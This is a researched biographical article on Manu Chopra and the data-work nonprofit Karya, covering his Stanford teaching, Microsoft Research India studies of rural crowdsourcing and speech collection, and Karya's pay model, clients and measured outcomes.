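# Manu Chopra: from Stanford to founding and leading Karya

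## Education and first projects, to 2017

Manu Chopra is an Indian computer scientist and social entrepreneur. He is co-founder and chief executive of Karya, a Bengaluru nonprofit that pays low-income people, mostly in rural India, to produce recordings, transcripts and other data used to train AI systems. In a typical job, workers read sentences aloud into a smartphone in their native language.

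This is called data work, which is paid human work that creates, labels or checks the data used to train and test AI systems. One person might draw boxes around the cars in a photograph, while another transcribes a recording. AI systems need this work because they learn from examples. A speech recogniser typically trains on thousands of hours of recordings, many paired with transcripts, and adjusts until its output matches the transcripts. A language model learns in a similar way from text, by repeatedly predicting the next word. With too few examples, these systems make poor predictions, especially for dialects and turns of phrase missing from the data.

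Such examples are plentiful in English because people have been putting it online for decades. They are scarce in Kannada, the main language of the southern Indian state of Karnataka, although about 60 million people speak it. In a 2023 profile of Chopra and Karya, Time counted about 30,000 Wikipedia articles in Kannada and 6 million in English. Kannada is therefore a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text or recorded speech, however many people speak it, and AI handles it poorly as a result. Developers of an English system can mostly gather what already exists, but for Kannada they have to pay people to make more, and Karya sells data to meet that demand. Chopra gave a slightly different explanation to the Indian broadcaster NDTV in 2026, saying that AI is worse in Tamil than in English because fewer Tamil speakers have trained it. Having more Tamil speakers train AI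 could help, but their absence doesn't explain the gap as well, because most of the people whose English went into these systems were just writing on the web.

Chopra told Time that he grew up in a basti, an informal settlement, beside a railway line in Delhi, went to a local school run by an NGO, and won a scholarship to a private school in ninth grade. He said his path was still "significantly easier than most people's in India", because both his parents were educated, his family was upper-caste and he lived in a major city. His family's circumstances had apparently improved by his later schooldays. In *Anti molestation Device for Women*, the National Innovation Foundation's profile of him as a young inventor, he credits his father with working his way up from little money to a comfortable home.

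### The wristwatch device

In class 11 at GD Goenka Public School in Delhi, Chopra made a watch that would give an attacker an electric shock. According to the National Innovation Foundation, a body the Indian government set up to encourage inventors, the watch monitors the wearer's pulse and the speed of her nerve impulses. When it senses a jump, it electrifies its upper face to shock a man who has seized her wrist and give her a moment to run. The Foundation said the design assumes that an attack raises the pulse and that attackers usually go for the wrist. Both assumptions can fail, since running for a bus also raises the pulse and an attacker can grab a sleeve instead. Zee News' *Indian schoolboy invents anti-molestation device for women* adds that the wearer must get the dial against the attacker's bare skin.

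Chopra's watch predates the December 2012 gang rape of a woman on a Delhi bus, although Time presents it as his response, at 17, to that attack. Rediff's *Meet India's most innovative young minds* (2011) showed Chopra and his device on 17 November 2011, among the winners of that year's IGNITE contest for schoolchildren, and the patent application has a 2011 number. Chopra's remark to Time that it is hard to criticise "an 11th grade kid" also fits the earlier date, since he would have been in class 12 by the time of the attack.

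Early reports suggest a more personal motive. His sister was 12, and the family did not like her to go out after dark. Zee News also quotes him as saying that he got the idea when he read about the Foundation's competition. Either he or the magazine may later have mixed up the order of events. The 2012 attack did prompt inventions of this kind. Krishnan (2014), in *Electric bra*, described a shock-giving undergarment that an engineering student, Manisha Mohan, designed in response to it. Chopra's watch was also in the news again while he was in class 12, when SiliconIndia's *Teenagers Invent Gadgets for Women Safety* featured it.

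The press coverage was favourable but not very careful. Chopra said that he had built the watch in about six days and expected it to sell for as little as 122 rupees, and Zee News quoted him as promising a "feeble" shock. SiliconIndia reported that the shock reached 8 amperes and could paralyse a man for five to ten minutes. The 8-ampere figure cannot be right, since a tenth of an ampere through the chest can stop a heart. *Stanford students put computer science skills to social good*, a Stanford News article from his undergraduate years, reports that he patented the device and received an "Innovator of the Year" award from a former president of India. The Foundation's own record shows only that it filed a patent application in his name and that he won an IGNITE award, which went to 32 young people that year out of some 4,100 entries. Companies had shown interest in selling the watch, but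 the Foundation wanted the prototype refined and tested first.

A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, the former president, handed out the IGNITE prizes and, according to Time, encouraged Chopra to apply for a scholarship at Stanford. Chopra recalls that all he thought he knew about the university was that Steve Jobs had studied there, which was wrong. He has since criticized his own invention, telling Time that technologists tend to see a problem and build something, and that his watch had been "a very technical solution" to endemic sexual violence. The Foundation doubted whether the watch would work as designed, but Chopra's objection would apply even if it did, because a watch does not address why the streets were unsafe.

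### Stanford

Chopra arrived in California in 2013. On his first night, he told Time, the students in his dormitory took turns explaining how they would make their first billion dollars, and he felt that he had come to the wrong place. He describes himself at that point as a "techno-utopian", but he lost that belief as he learned in class how IBM had built systems that supported apartheid in South Africa.

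Chopra helped to found the student group CS+Social Good with his roommate, Lawrence Lin Murata. In autumn 2014 Murata, then in his second year, heard the computer science lecturer Keith Schwarz say in class that no campus organisation used computing for social ends, and he discussed it with Chopra that night. Edward Wang and Vicki Niu were the other two founders, and Schwarz became faculty sponsor. According to The Stanford Daily's *CS+Social Good looks to consolidate student activism in computer science* (2015), Chopra and Murata were co-presidents, and the university had not yet recognised the group. Stanford News reported that 216 people signed up for the first event, a mixer in a basement. Chopra said that by autumn 2015 he was spending 30 to 40 hours a week on the group.

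Much of that time went into teaching. Murata and Chopra led the group's first course, CS 90SI, that autumn. More than 300 students applied for 20 places. Students learned web development and worked in teams of five for four outside partners, including the government of Delhi and SIRUM, a nonprofit that passes surplus medicines to clinics for the poor. The Delhi team built a website where citizens could check whether politicians were keeping their manifesto promises and comment on finished projects. Chopra, who had grown up seeing such promises go unfulfilled, described the project as a way to rebuild trust.

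While the course was still running, Chopra told Stanford News that its projects would reach more than 25 million people by the end of the year. Eighteen months later, The Stanford Daily's *Impact Journalism Day* (2017) reported that the four projects had "collectively reached" 25 million. Neither article explains the count. Twenty students working for one term could reach that total only by counting everyone their partners might serve, so the figure is best read as the size of the potential audience. Delhi alone had nearly 17 million residents at the 2011 census. In the 2017 article, Chopra himself cautioned that reaching millions through a class project does not save lives in the way that a malaria shot can.

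By the 2016–17 academic year the group was helping to run four student-taught classes:

- CS 50, the successor to CS 90SI, took 50 students through 12 projects in a quarter, on subjects such as sanitation in Kenya and tribal rights in India.
- CS 51 and CS 52, together called the Studio, gave teams 20 weeks to choose a problem and build a product for a partner such as the American Civil Liberties Union.
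- CS 106S was the fourth.

Outside the classroom, the group offered five summer fellowships of $5,000 each for work at nonprofits. It also ran "task forces" for urgent requests. One task force worked with Google Ideas to counter online recruitment by the militant group ISIS. Early in 2017, the group started an after-school coding programme at a middle school in Hillsborough, near the campus.

In later biographies of Chopra, NDTV says he worked as an instructor at Stanford from 2015, and *Manu Chopra*, a page by the social entrepreneurship funder Echoing Green, credits him with several "tech for good" courses in the computer science department. Both descriptions are fair, though they could suggest a staff post. Chopra was a third-year undergraduate, teaching other undergraduates with the department's support. Reports from the time attribute one course to him, CS 90SI. Other students, Vinamrata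 Singal and later Gloria Chua, led the Studio.

CS+Social Good was not Stanford's first student group focused on technology and impact, though Echoing Green says it was and Global Indian's *Manu Chopra* (2024) repeats the claim. A student named Sam King founded Code the Change at Stanford in 2009 to bring volunteer programmers together with nonprofits, according to Careers with Code's *Coding for good*. The Stanford Daily's *Coding for a cause* (2012) described the club's 24-hour "Code Jam", at which three students wrote software for SIRUM, the nonprofit that Chopra's class took on three years later. In July 2013, before Chopra had started at Stanford, Jacobs (2013), in *Code the Change Course!*, invited nonprofits to bring projects to a new ten-week class for computer science students. That class had the same number as Chopra's, CS90SI, and the same format, though the shared number may mean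 only that the department kept it for student-led courses. Jacobs put out a similar call for spring 2014 in *Code the Change Class Projects in the Spring!* (2014).

The founders made a narrower claim at the time. Murata told The Stanford Daily in February 2015 that earlier efforts had mostly come from isolated groups, and that he wanted one group to connect them. By that description, CS+Social Good did something new, and it grew into a teaching programme larger than a yearly hackathon. Some more recent biographies, including the Elevate Prize's *Manu Chopra* (2026), omit the word "first".

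The group's members had also thought about the limits of technology. Writing for the group, Chaudhary and Murata (2015) argued in *Can Tech Be Used For Social Good?* that technology is a neutral tool whose effects depend on who directs it and what Silicon Valley's investors choose to fund. Two years later, Chopra called technology "a great amplifier of human intent and capacity, not a substitute". This is close to the view of Kentaro Toyama, a co-founder of Microsoft Research India who had recently spoken to the group's students, and is a stronger claim than neutrality. If technology only multiplies what is already there, it will do little where people cannot get access to it or where nobody is on the ground to help. Chopra himself concluded that the people most in need are best helped in person.

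Other students thought that even this conceded too much. In early 2017 four of them started a group called EthiCS. *New student group tackles ethical issues in computer science* (2017), in The Stanford Daily, reported that the group asked whether anyone should be using computer science to address social inequality at all. CS+Social Good had no real answer in its courses, which treated software as useful once a partner had asked for it. But its leaders did present the disagreement to students. Chopra said that CS+Social Good's job was to make students think without telling them what to think.

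In the spring of 2017, the founders worried most about whether the group would continue after they graduated, and it has. The Brown Daily Herald (2019) reported that Brown University modelled a course partly on Stanford's, and students at New York University formed their own CS+Social Good club. The summer fellowship still runs, with a base stipend of $7,000 according to Stanford University's *2026 CS + Social Good Summer Self-Designed Fellowship*.

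In 2016, according to NDTV, Chopra was a research intern at Microsoft, working on problems in health care and on cheaper access to technology. He studied computer science at Stanford and graduated in 2017. As a schoolboy he had told Rediff that he could not take orders from anyone and wanted his own company, and by his third year at Stanford he planned to start a nonprofit instead. He first returned to Microsoft, where he spent the next few years. According to Global Indian, he joined its research laboratory in India when he moved back in 2017, while NDTV says his fellowship there began in 2018, after a few smaller projects.

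## Research at Microsoft Research India: can villagers do digital work on a phone?

One of Chopra's first field visits for Microsoft Research was to a Mumbai AI data company that Time does not name. He recalls a hot, dirty room where about 30 men sat hunched over laptops, labelling images. They told him they earned 30 rupees an hour, a little under $0.40. By his own account, the data was worth at least ten times as much, but he told Time he did not have the heart to tell them.

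A shorter Time profile dates the visit to 2017, when Chopra was 21 and new to the job. This supports the earlier of the two reported dates for his return to Microsoft. *Digital Labor* (2020), Microsoft Research India's page on the project that followed, also supports it, giving a start date of July 2017. In *A conversation with Manu Chopra of Karya* (Samarthya-Howard, 2025), Chopra said he and Vivek Seshadri came up with the idea at the laboratory that year. NDTV's later date may be when a formal fellowship began.

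Seshadri, Chopra's boss, had a doctorate in computer architecture and had moved back to India to work on problems that affect people directly. The two set out to learn whether poor villagers could earn money from digital work. They called the project Karya, which means "work" in several Indian languages.

The team started from crowdsourcing, which splits a large job among many people. Each person does small pieces of work called microtasks, such as typing a single word. In a podcast from Microsoft Research India (2020), Seshadri explained why villagers could not use the existing crowdsourcing platforms. The tasks were in English, and the platforms assumed a computer and a constant internet connection. Few villagers had heard of digital work, and they did not believe anyone would pay them for it until the money came. Companies that might have supplied work first asked Seshadri whether they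 could trust the quality of rural labour, so the team began by measuring accuracy.

### Typing words in Amale and Soda

The first task was typing. Indian government offices hold handwritten records in local languages, full of names and addresses, and someone has to type them out before a computer can search them. *Exploring Crowdsourced Work in Low-Resource Settings* (2019), by Chopra, Medhi Thies and four colleagues, describes the Android app they built, which showed users a picture of one word at a time to type. Chopra was the first author.

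The words were in Devanagari, the script of both Hindi and Marathi. Most villagers could read it but had never typed it. On WhatsApp they wrote their language in English letters, each with their own rough spellings, which were unsuitable for an official record. So they had to learn Swarachakra, a Devanagari keyboard from the engineering institute IIT Bombay. Seshadri said they learned it quickly.

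The team ran the study in two villages with volunteers using cheap smartphones. In Amale, a tribal village in Maharashtra with no mobile signal, 12 people each typed more than 8,000 Marathi words from computer-rendered images and got 94.5% right. In Soda, in Rajasthan, the researchers gave 32 people 6,000 handwritten Hindi words, and accuracy averaged 96.7%. The two scores can't be used to tell which kind of image was easier, because the people and the language also differed, but the higher score in Soda is a little surprising, since handwriting is normally harder to read than print.

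Workers earned 0.5 rupees a word plus bonuses, so anyone who finished all 6,000 words in Soda made at least 3,000 rupees. In Amale, workers earned about 50 to 60 rupees an hour, equivalent to 100 to 120 words at the basic rate. That was nearly double what the men in Mumbai said they earned and about double the minimum wage in Maharashtra, which the team put at 201 rupees for an eight-hour day, or 25 rupees an hour. It was far below the $5 an hour that Karya later promised as an independent organisation.

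In interviews, the workers said they liked the extra income and being able to work anywhere, at any time. Many enjoyed working in groups with neighbours, and some began to use more Hindi on WhatsApp. They were so keen that Chopra and colleagues recommended limiting use of the app. Seshadri thought the workers were accurate partly because of this enthusiasm and partly because they feared not being paid for careless work. If so, the two-week study was too short to show whether they would stay accurate over months, when typing single words would be less of a novelty.

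The results are also weak evidence about the average villager. The samples were small, most participants were men, and all had volunteered. They had to be able to read, which by the team's figures ruled out 29% of rural Indians in 2014.

The researchers also trained the participants in person. Because the study had no untrained group, it cannot support Time's report that the research had confirmed that people could do accurate work "even with no training". It supports the more modest claim that a short introduction was enough for people who could already read the language.

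### Checking the answers by matching

At 96.7% accuracy, about one word in 30 is still wrong, and a buyer cannot tell which. The researchers therefore gave each word to two people who worked separately. The system accepted an answer once two people had typed the same thing, and it sent the word to more people if the first two disagreed. This raised accuracy to 98.9%, because two people seldom make the same mistake.

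It also roughly doubled the cost. With bonuses, one typed answer cost 0.58 rupees on average, so two cost 1.16. The reported cost was 1.19 rupees a word, and the extra 0.03 paid for settling disagreements. This is consistent with the accuracy of individual workers. If each person is right 96.7% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will be right on 93.5% of words (0.967 × 0.967). Nearly all the other 6.5% will need at least a third answer, which brings the average to about 2.07 answers a word, at a cost of 1.20 rupees.

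The researchers gave the same words to a professional transcription firm for comparison. The firm's first results had a problem with Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Some Devanagari letters can be stored in more than one way, so a computer may treat two identical-looking words as different. The researchers corrected for this, then worked out how the firm would have done without its systematic errors, mistakes it made in the same way each time.

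| Method | Cost per word (rupees) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One villager | 0.58 | 96.7% |
| Villagers, with matching | 1.19 | 98.9% |
| Firm, after Unicode corrections | 1.00 | 93.5% |
| Firm, with all systematic errors fixed | 1.00 | 98.4% |

Seshadri said on the Microsoft Research India podcast that the villagers had "outperformed" the firm, which is true of the work the firm delivered. But if a client noticed a repeated mistake and asked the firm to correct it everywhere, the villagers' lead would shrink to half a percentage point, at a price 19% higher. The paper's abstract summarizes the result better, saying only that the villagers performed "comparably" to the firm.

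Even that comparison may slightly favour the villagers. The handwritten words came with no answer key, so the researchers counted the majority answer as correct. When most of the villagers misread a word in the same way, the firm's correct reading was marked wrong. The 1.19 rupees also includes only what the workers were paid, not the cost of building the app or sending researchers to train people in remote villages, whereas a firm's price normally has to cover its overheads.

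These are reasons to doubt that villagers were better or cheaper than professionals, but they do not undermine the main finding that people new to this work could do it about as well for a similar price. The doubtful buyers had wanted to know whether that was possible.

### Reading Marathi aloud

The next study moved from typing to speech, for which there was more demand. Kalika Bali, a linguist at the laboratory, was trying to build voice technology for all of India's languages and had too few recordings with matching transcripts. Marathi has about 83 million speakers, yet one of the leading open collections held only 168 hours of it. Having people read prepared sentences aloud is an easy way to get more, since the transcripts already exist.

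University students usually did this work in India, because researchers could reach them easily. Abraham, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Speech Data for Low-Resource Languages from Low-Income Workers*, compared them with poorer speakers. Chopra is fifth of the ten authors, but the list runs alphabetically by first name, so his place in it says nothing about how much he did. The study had three groups of 12:

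- villagers in Amale, aged 18 to 63, all from families below the poverty line
- residents of Shenda Park, a slum in the small city of Kolhapur where most families have a member affected by leprosy, and where many of the participants were unemployed or begged at temples and mosques
- engineering students in Mumbai, all of them women.

The researchers lent the first two groups phones that cost less than $50, along with earphones. The app worked offline and used hand-drawn buttons, such as a person talking into a phone for "record". Participants learned the app from a short video and, in Amale, an hour with the researchers, who then left for two weeks. Younger people helped older ones, some of whom had never seen a smartphone.

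Everyone read the same 3,000 sentences from children's stories and earned 3,000 rupees. Two weeks of full-time work at the minimum wage would have paid 2,814 rupees, and the reading took much less time than that. An average recording from Amale lasted under five seconds, so the whole set came to about four hours of audio. Even if the work took four times that long because participants practised, listened back and recorded again, they earned nearly 190 rupees an hour, more than three times the rate for typing.

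The study produced 109 hours of speech, which the team released for free. To check the recordings, the team adapted a Hindi speech recogniser, because it had no Marathi one and the two languages share most of their sounds. The program tried to transcribe each recording and align the text with the sentence the speaker was supposed to read. A recording passed if the two matched closely enough. The researchers then trained the recogniser further on most of the new recordings and repeated the test on the rest.

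| Group | Recordings | Hours | Passed before training | Passed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, Mumbai | 29,561 | 30.6 | 67.6% | 71.2% |
| Villagers, Amale | 26,593 | 34.8 | 63.9% | 81.7% |
| Slum residents, Kolhapur | 36,317 | 43.9 | 65.1% | 76.9% |

The students were slightly ahead at first and clearly behind afterwards. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the poorer groups' recordings were of comparable quality, which is sound. They also conclude that the jump for Amale shows how badly earlier training data had covered rural speech. That is plausible, but two-thirds of the new recordings came from the poorer groups, so the extra training would have tuned the recogniser more to their voices than to the students'. The villagers also read more slowly, which may have made their speech easier to recognise.

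The paper's recording counts are also inconsistent. According to the paper, all 36 people recorded all 3,000 sentences, which would make 108,000 recordings, but its own table adds up to 92,471. About a quarter of Amale's recordings are missing, while Kolhapur has 317 too many. Lost files and repeated recordings could account for this, but the paper gives no explanation. If the team threw out bad recordings from Amale before the test, the village's score would overstate the quality of its work.

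The researchers also listened to about half an hour of recordings that had failed the first test. The recogniser had wrongly rejected 24% of them, and in another 19% the reader had mispronounced or misunderstood a word. A later check of about 30 failed recordings from each group found more stumbling among the villagers and more background noise among the students. The team expected better training to fix most of these problems.

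The groups differed most in how they felt about the work. Several students called it boring, but nobody in Amale or Kolhapur did. An unemployed man in Kolhapur remembered paying outsiders to teach him English and told the researchers, "Now, you are giving us money so you can learn Marathi." A woman in Amale, where there were no books or newspapers, had been reading the scraps of newspaper that traders threw away after eating their samosas. For her, the stories were part of the reward. A list of unconnected sentences would probably have less of that appeal.

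### Getting the work to the right people

In these early studies the researchers went back to the village to collect the recordings, which would be impractical for hundreds of villages. By 2020 the team had built the "Karya Box", a small local server with its own Wi-Fi. Villagers' phones fetched tasks from the box and sent their answers to it. Someone who already travelled to town could carry the box there every day or every week to exchange data with the main server. In one village that normally had a good connection, an internet shutdown took the network down for the first week, and the system still worked.

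Deciding who should get the work was harder. Chopra told Samarthya-Howard about a pilot in 2017 or 2018 in which the team assumed that people could just download the app. They posted a message in a village WhatsApp group in the middle of the day, offering work to the first 100 people to sign up. All 100 were men, and most had the same surname, because one man had seen the message and called his relatives. Surnames in India often indicate caste, and Time reports that the men came from a dominant-caste community. "Knowledge flows through the channels of power," Chopra told the magazine. The men were poor too, and he did not object to employing them, but the offer had gone to people who had a phone in their hands at midday and to those they knew.

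The team responded by recruiting through nonprofits that already worked in the villages. These groups choose people according to income and diversity requirements and give them the access codes they need to start work. Chopra said the codes helped ensure that at least 60% of workers were women. He also admitted that recruiting this way does not necessarily scale as well as an open app. But it helps the data as well as the workers, because recordings of 100 men from one extended family would do little to train a speech recogniser to understand anyone else.

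The change was not yet visible in April 2021, when Microsoft Research India released a set of Hindi recordings made in Soda by about 58 men and 40 women. Either the 60% target came later than Chopra's story suggests, or the team did not apply it to that study.

An access code also does not remove every obstacle. In *Feeling Proud, Feeling Embarrassed*, Varanasi, Siddarth and colleagues (2022) studied low-income Indian women doing crowdsourced work and found that many struggled even to get their families' permission. Seshadri, a co-author, had earlier been struck by how some women who were not allowed to leave the house could work from home on a phone, and earned money for the first time. But a phone does not help women whose families forbid them to work at all.

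Seshadri was more worried about what would happen when the work stopped. At the end of each two-week study, people asked when the team was coming back. He warned that the work could only supplement an income, because each new worker leaves less work for the others. He said villagers needed to hear this at the start.

By the time Chopra and Seshadri left to turn the project into an independent nonprofit, Microsoft had made the platform open source. Javed, Bhogale and colleagues used it to collect 1,684 hours of speech in 12 languages for *IndicSUPERB* (2022). Their checkers rejected nearly 60% of recordings until the team told people to practise each sentence first and to record at night, when it was quieter. Javed, Nawale and colleagues adapted the app for *INDICVOICES* (2024), a collection of 7,348 hours of speech from 16,237 speakers in 22 languages, and had a coordinator sit with each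 person who used it.

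## Founding and running Karya

Chopra and Seshadri founded Karya with a grant from Microsoft Research, and Microsoft took no equity. Safiya Husain, who had spent ten years measuring results at the nonprofit STAR Education, joined as the third co-founder and became chief impact officer. Seshadri became chief technology officer, and Chopra, who had worked under him, became chief executive.

Accounts differ on when this happened. Time and the DRK Foundation, one of Karya's funders, give 2021, while Chopra told Samarthya-Howard that Karya became independent in November 2022. He also said that the Gates Foundation made a $2.1 million grant 14 days after Karya started, and Karya's annual report, *2023 End of the Year*, dates the Gates partnership to January 2023. Together, these dates fit a start in late 2022 much better. Perhaps the founders set up the organisation in 2021 and began to run it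 separately from Microsoft a year later.

In 2023 Karya was a US nonprofit that controlled a nonprofit and a for-profit company in India. The company has to donate any profit left after paying the workers, and the Indian nonprofit reinvests it. Chopra told Time that Karya was set up this way because Indian law lets nonprofits earn no more than 20% of their income from the market. Karya could not run on donations alone, so it needed a company to make sales.

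The magazine's reporter was sceptical, because the outsourcing company Sama had also begun as a nonprofit fighting poverty and later became a business. Some of the Kenyans who worked for Sama on ChatGPT earned less than $2 an hour and said the material had traumatised them. Chopra replied that Karya's founders have no reason to sacrifice workers' wages for a lucrative contract, since they cannot keep the profit. Karya had also turned down four offers of content moderation work, which would have exposed its workers to similar material.

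The structure Chopra described addresses greed, but not pressure from clients, who can take their business elsewhere. A nonprofit that wants to grow faces that pressure too, and nothing in the structure sets what workers earn. Subhashree Dutta of The/Nudge Institute, an incubator that had given Karya $20,000, thought that Karya could stay true to its values but had not yet been tested much.

### Where a client's $100 goes

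Chopra explained the finances to Samarthya-Howard with an example. If Google pays $100 for a dataset, about $75 goes to the workers and $25 covers Karya's costs. Karya then lists the dataset for sale again. If Microsoft buys it for another $100, the workers who made it receive the full $100 as a royalty, which Karya divides according to the hours each worked.

The resale is possible because Google bought a non-exclusive dataset. An exclusive dataset, which only one client may buy, costs about ten times as much. At the same split, workers would get $750 from an exclusive sale of $1,000, so a non-exclusive dataset would need seven resales to earn them more. Chopra said that Indian-language data was still mostly non-exclusive because it consisted of basic building blocks that no company needed to own. He expected more demand for exclusive data as the work became more specialised.

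Karya describes the workers as the owners of the data "in principle", but they actually have a claim on future income, while Karya handles the sales.

Other figures for the workers' share range from 70% to 81%. According to the Mulago Foundation's *Karya*, a funder's assessment last updated in April 2026, Karya keeps about 30% of each contract and aims to reduce that to 20%. Karya states on one of its websites that wages made up 81% of its revenue from data contracts in the previous fiscal year. Even 70% is far more than the 10% or less that Chopra estimates the men labelling images in Mumbai had received.

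Chopra also said Karya breaks even on every project. In 2023, however, grants paid the salaries of all 24 full-time employees, so the client's $25 did not cover the full cost of running the organisation.

### Five dollars an hour, for a few hours

Karya promises at least $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage. Time followed villagers in Karnataka as they read sentences about tuberculosis aloud in Kannada, to help train a system that could answer questions about the disease. One of them, a teacher named Chandrika, earned 2,570 rupees ($31.30) for about six hours of reading and was due a 50% bonus once Karya had checked the recordings. She made roughly the same amount in a month of teaching, after bus fares.

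The project offered each person 1,287 recordings, and everyone the reporter met had finished them and run out of work. Chandrika's pay comes to about 2 rupees a recording, so hourly pay depends on how fast someone reads.

Karya told its workers from the start that the work was not a permanent job. Under the rules at the time, a worker who had earned $1,500, roughly a year's average income in India, had to give up their place to someone else. The tuberculosis project paid just under $50 even with the accuracy bonus, so a worker would have needed about 30 projects of that size to reach the cap. Chopra acknowledged that none of Karya's 30,000 workers had reached it.

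A few workers have since earned well over the cap, so Karya either dropped it or made exceptions. Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025) profiles Achat Wangsu, who had earned $3,000 checking data and travelling between villages in Arunachal Pradesh to train people on the app. A woman in Andhra Pradesh who worked on one project for years had earned $2,762, according to Karya's main website.

Karya has also rethought the purpose of the cap, which was meant to spread scarce work among as many people as possible. It now reports that its top 1% of earners differ from the rest mainly in that they have had continuous work and moved on to better-paid tasks. In 2026 it planned to provide steady work for 5,000 of its most vulnerable workers, at least 70% of them women, aiming to raise their incomes by at least 40% over the year.

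Karya has a financial reason to prefer this. Recruiting a worker costs it $4.20, according to the Mulago Foundation. The average worker earns about $24 in total. On Chopra's split, those earnings come from about $32 of contract revenue, which leaves Karya about $8 for its costs. Recruitment takes more than half of that $8, and a worker who stays for years costs no more to recruit.

### Clients and projects

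Most of Karya's work comes from companies, universities and the Indian government. Grants pay for expansion and for projects the market will not fund, such as data in tribal languages. Chopra said that, as of March 2025, the Gates Foundation was the only philanthropic funder that also paid workers' wages.

The largest project for which Karya has given a headcount was Project Vaani, which collected speech in Indian dialects from 2023 to May 2025. Karya was one of the partners and engaged nearly 48,000 people in 33 districts. It passed 100,000 workers in the month the project ended, so nearly half of all the workers it had ever signed up had worked on Vaani. The recordings are free for anyone to use, which helps developers who could not afford to buy them but leaves less data that can earn royalties.

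The Gates Foundation project, Sanmati, addresses gender bias. A language model trained on text in which most doctors are men and most nurses are women will tend to treat a doctor as male. Over two and a half years, 20,000 low-income women in eight states helped identify how this bias appears in six Indian languages and produced more than 15,000 sentences written with gender in mind. Karya and the foundation have since used this work to build ALIGN, a benchmark for testing AI systems. In March 2025, Chopra had put the number of women at 30,000.

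Kalika Bali, the Microsoft Research linguist who designed reading prompts for the foundation's project to reduce bias, told Time that Karya's data typically had an error rate below 1%, which she almost never saw elsewhere. She attributed this to Karya's relatively high wages. She is well placed to judge, but she is also an unpaid member of Karya's oversight board.

In Africa, Karya mainly supplies its software. Digital Green in Kenya and Leyu in Ethiopia design the tasks, recruit the workers and manage their pay, under rules on consent, wages and complaints that they share with Karya. The Mulago Foundation reports that a speech system built with the Kenyan recordings outperformed Gemini and GPT, but it doesn't describe the test. By July 2026, organisations had used the platform in seven countries.

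Karya has also moved from making training data to evaluating finished systems. With Microsoft Research India and the Collective Intelligence Project, it collected more than 20,000 questions that people actually ask, in 11 Indian languages, and used them to evaluate language models. In 2026 Anthropic announced that it was working with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project to test how well its models handle Indian tasks in fields such as agriculture and law. Specialist nonprofits, including Digital Green and the legal group Adalat AI, supply expertise, and Anthropic plans to publish the tests. According to Karya, its workers and the specialists judge Claude's answers in seven languages.

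This work should pay better than reading aloud, because Chopra has said that complex tasks earn up to 40 times the minimum wage, twice the rate for recording speech. The work is also harder, and may suit a student better than someone who reads with difficulty.

### How much workers have earned

By mid-2023, Karya had paid nearly $800,000 in wages. It had also distributed $116,000 in royalties to around 4,000 people, about $29 each on average, though none of the villagers Time met had received any.

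The 2025 annual report lists $3.2 million in direct wages paid since Karya began, although the figure appears under the heading "2025 In Numbers". The report gives no separate figure for royalties.

| Date | Workers | Wages paid to date | Average per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | 30,000 | $0.8 million | $27 |
| January 2026 | 134,565 | $3.2 million | $24 |
| July 2026 | over 200,000 | $4.42 million | under $22 |

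The later counts include everyone "onboarded", some of whom may never have worked, and leaving them out would raise the average. Many others had only just joined. Even so, the average has stayed at around five hours' pay while the workforce has grown more than sixfold.

Chopra told Samarthya-Howard in March 2025 that Karya had brought work to over 100,000 people, but according to Karya's annual report, it started that year with just over 50,000 workers and did not reach 100,000 until May.

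According to the same report, the total Karya paid in wages rose 6.8-fold from 2024 to 2025. Karya had paid $800,000 by mid-2023, which leaves about $2.4 million for the following two and a half years. It can therefore have paid at most about $300,000 in 2024, a very low base for the increase, and at most about $2.1 million in 2025.

These sums are too small to support the claim in Chopra's speaker biography for the INK conference that his work moved "over 100,000 rural Indians out of extreme poverty" in three years. The World Bank's line for extreme poverty was then $2.15 a day, so $24 would keep one person at that line for 11 days. It is also doubtful that most of the workers were extremely poor to begin with. Karya describes its average worker as a woman in her early twenties who has studied to class 11 or 12, and says that fewer than a third of workers are enrolled in any government welfare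 scheme. The workers profiled on its website include a pharmacist and an electrical engineer with a postgraduate diploma in business.

Karya more recently claimed that it raised workers' annual incomes by an average of 25.8% in the 2025–26 fiscal year. The baseline, which workers reported in a survey, is very low because 72% of them previously had no income of their own. MIT Solve's *Karya*, the organisation's entry in a 2026 competition, gives average prior earnings as $156 a year, which would make the gain about $40. The entry calls this a rise in household income, which appears to be a mistake. The Mulago Foundation put the average gain at about $21 on a household income of $400, or 5%, against a target of 25%.

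For some workers a small sum still matters a great deal. Chandrika put her pay towards a medical loan her family had taken out for her sister, who died. A student in Maharashtra used his pay for his semester fees. In its 2025 report, Karya described the work as "helpful" for most people and "consequential" for some, which is a fairer description than the biography's.

### What the trials measured

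Chopra told Samarthya-Howard that Karya had done two randomised trials with J-PAL, a research centre that tests ways of reducing poverty. One has published results. *Bringing Work Home* (Ho, Jalota and Karandikar, 2024) studied women without paid work from 1,670 lower-middle-income households in and around Kolkata. The women could read Hindi or Bengali and had access to a smartphone, and 69% had never had a paid job.

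The researchers offered some of the women a month of part-time speech work on Karya's app and a comparison group nothing. The work paid about 1 rupee a task, up to a total of 4,000 rupees. Some women could work only from a neighbourhood office. Others could work from home, with or without fixed hours and with or without permission to look after children while working.

Only 15% of the women offered office work started it, compared with 48% of those who could work at home, look after their children while working and choose their hours. Working from home accounted for about half of the difference, and combining the job with childcare accounted for the other half. Choosing their hours made no significant difference, perhaps because women working at home could set aside a regular time for the job.

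Two to three months later the researchers offered everyone a new job. Women were 5 percentage points more likely to start it if their first offer had been for more flexible work. Among women offered an office job this time, those whose first offer had been more flexible were 8 points more likely to accept than those who had received no earlier offer. The experience also made women with traditional views somewhat more favourable to women working.

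Among women willing to work at the office, those whom the researchers randomly allowed to stay at home worked 20% more slowly and 4% less accurately, because they worked in shorter, more interrupted stretches. They were paid by the task, so they earned less per hour. A mother recording sentences for Karya between chores would also work more slowly and earn less per hour.

The trial is good evidence that phone work can reach women whom an office job would not, but it did not test whether Karya reduces poverty. Some later summaries go beyond the findings. Karya's *End of the Year Report* (2024) attributes the tripling to "high wages and work flexibility", but the experiment varied only the flexibility. Karya's website describes the work as "formal jobs", but it was a month of piecework. The Mulago Foundation reports that the model made workers 18 percentage points more likely to apply for formal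 jobs, a figure that appears in neither the paper's abstract nor J-PAL's summary, *Improving Female Labor Force Participation through Flexible, Internet-mediated Gig Work in India*.

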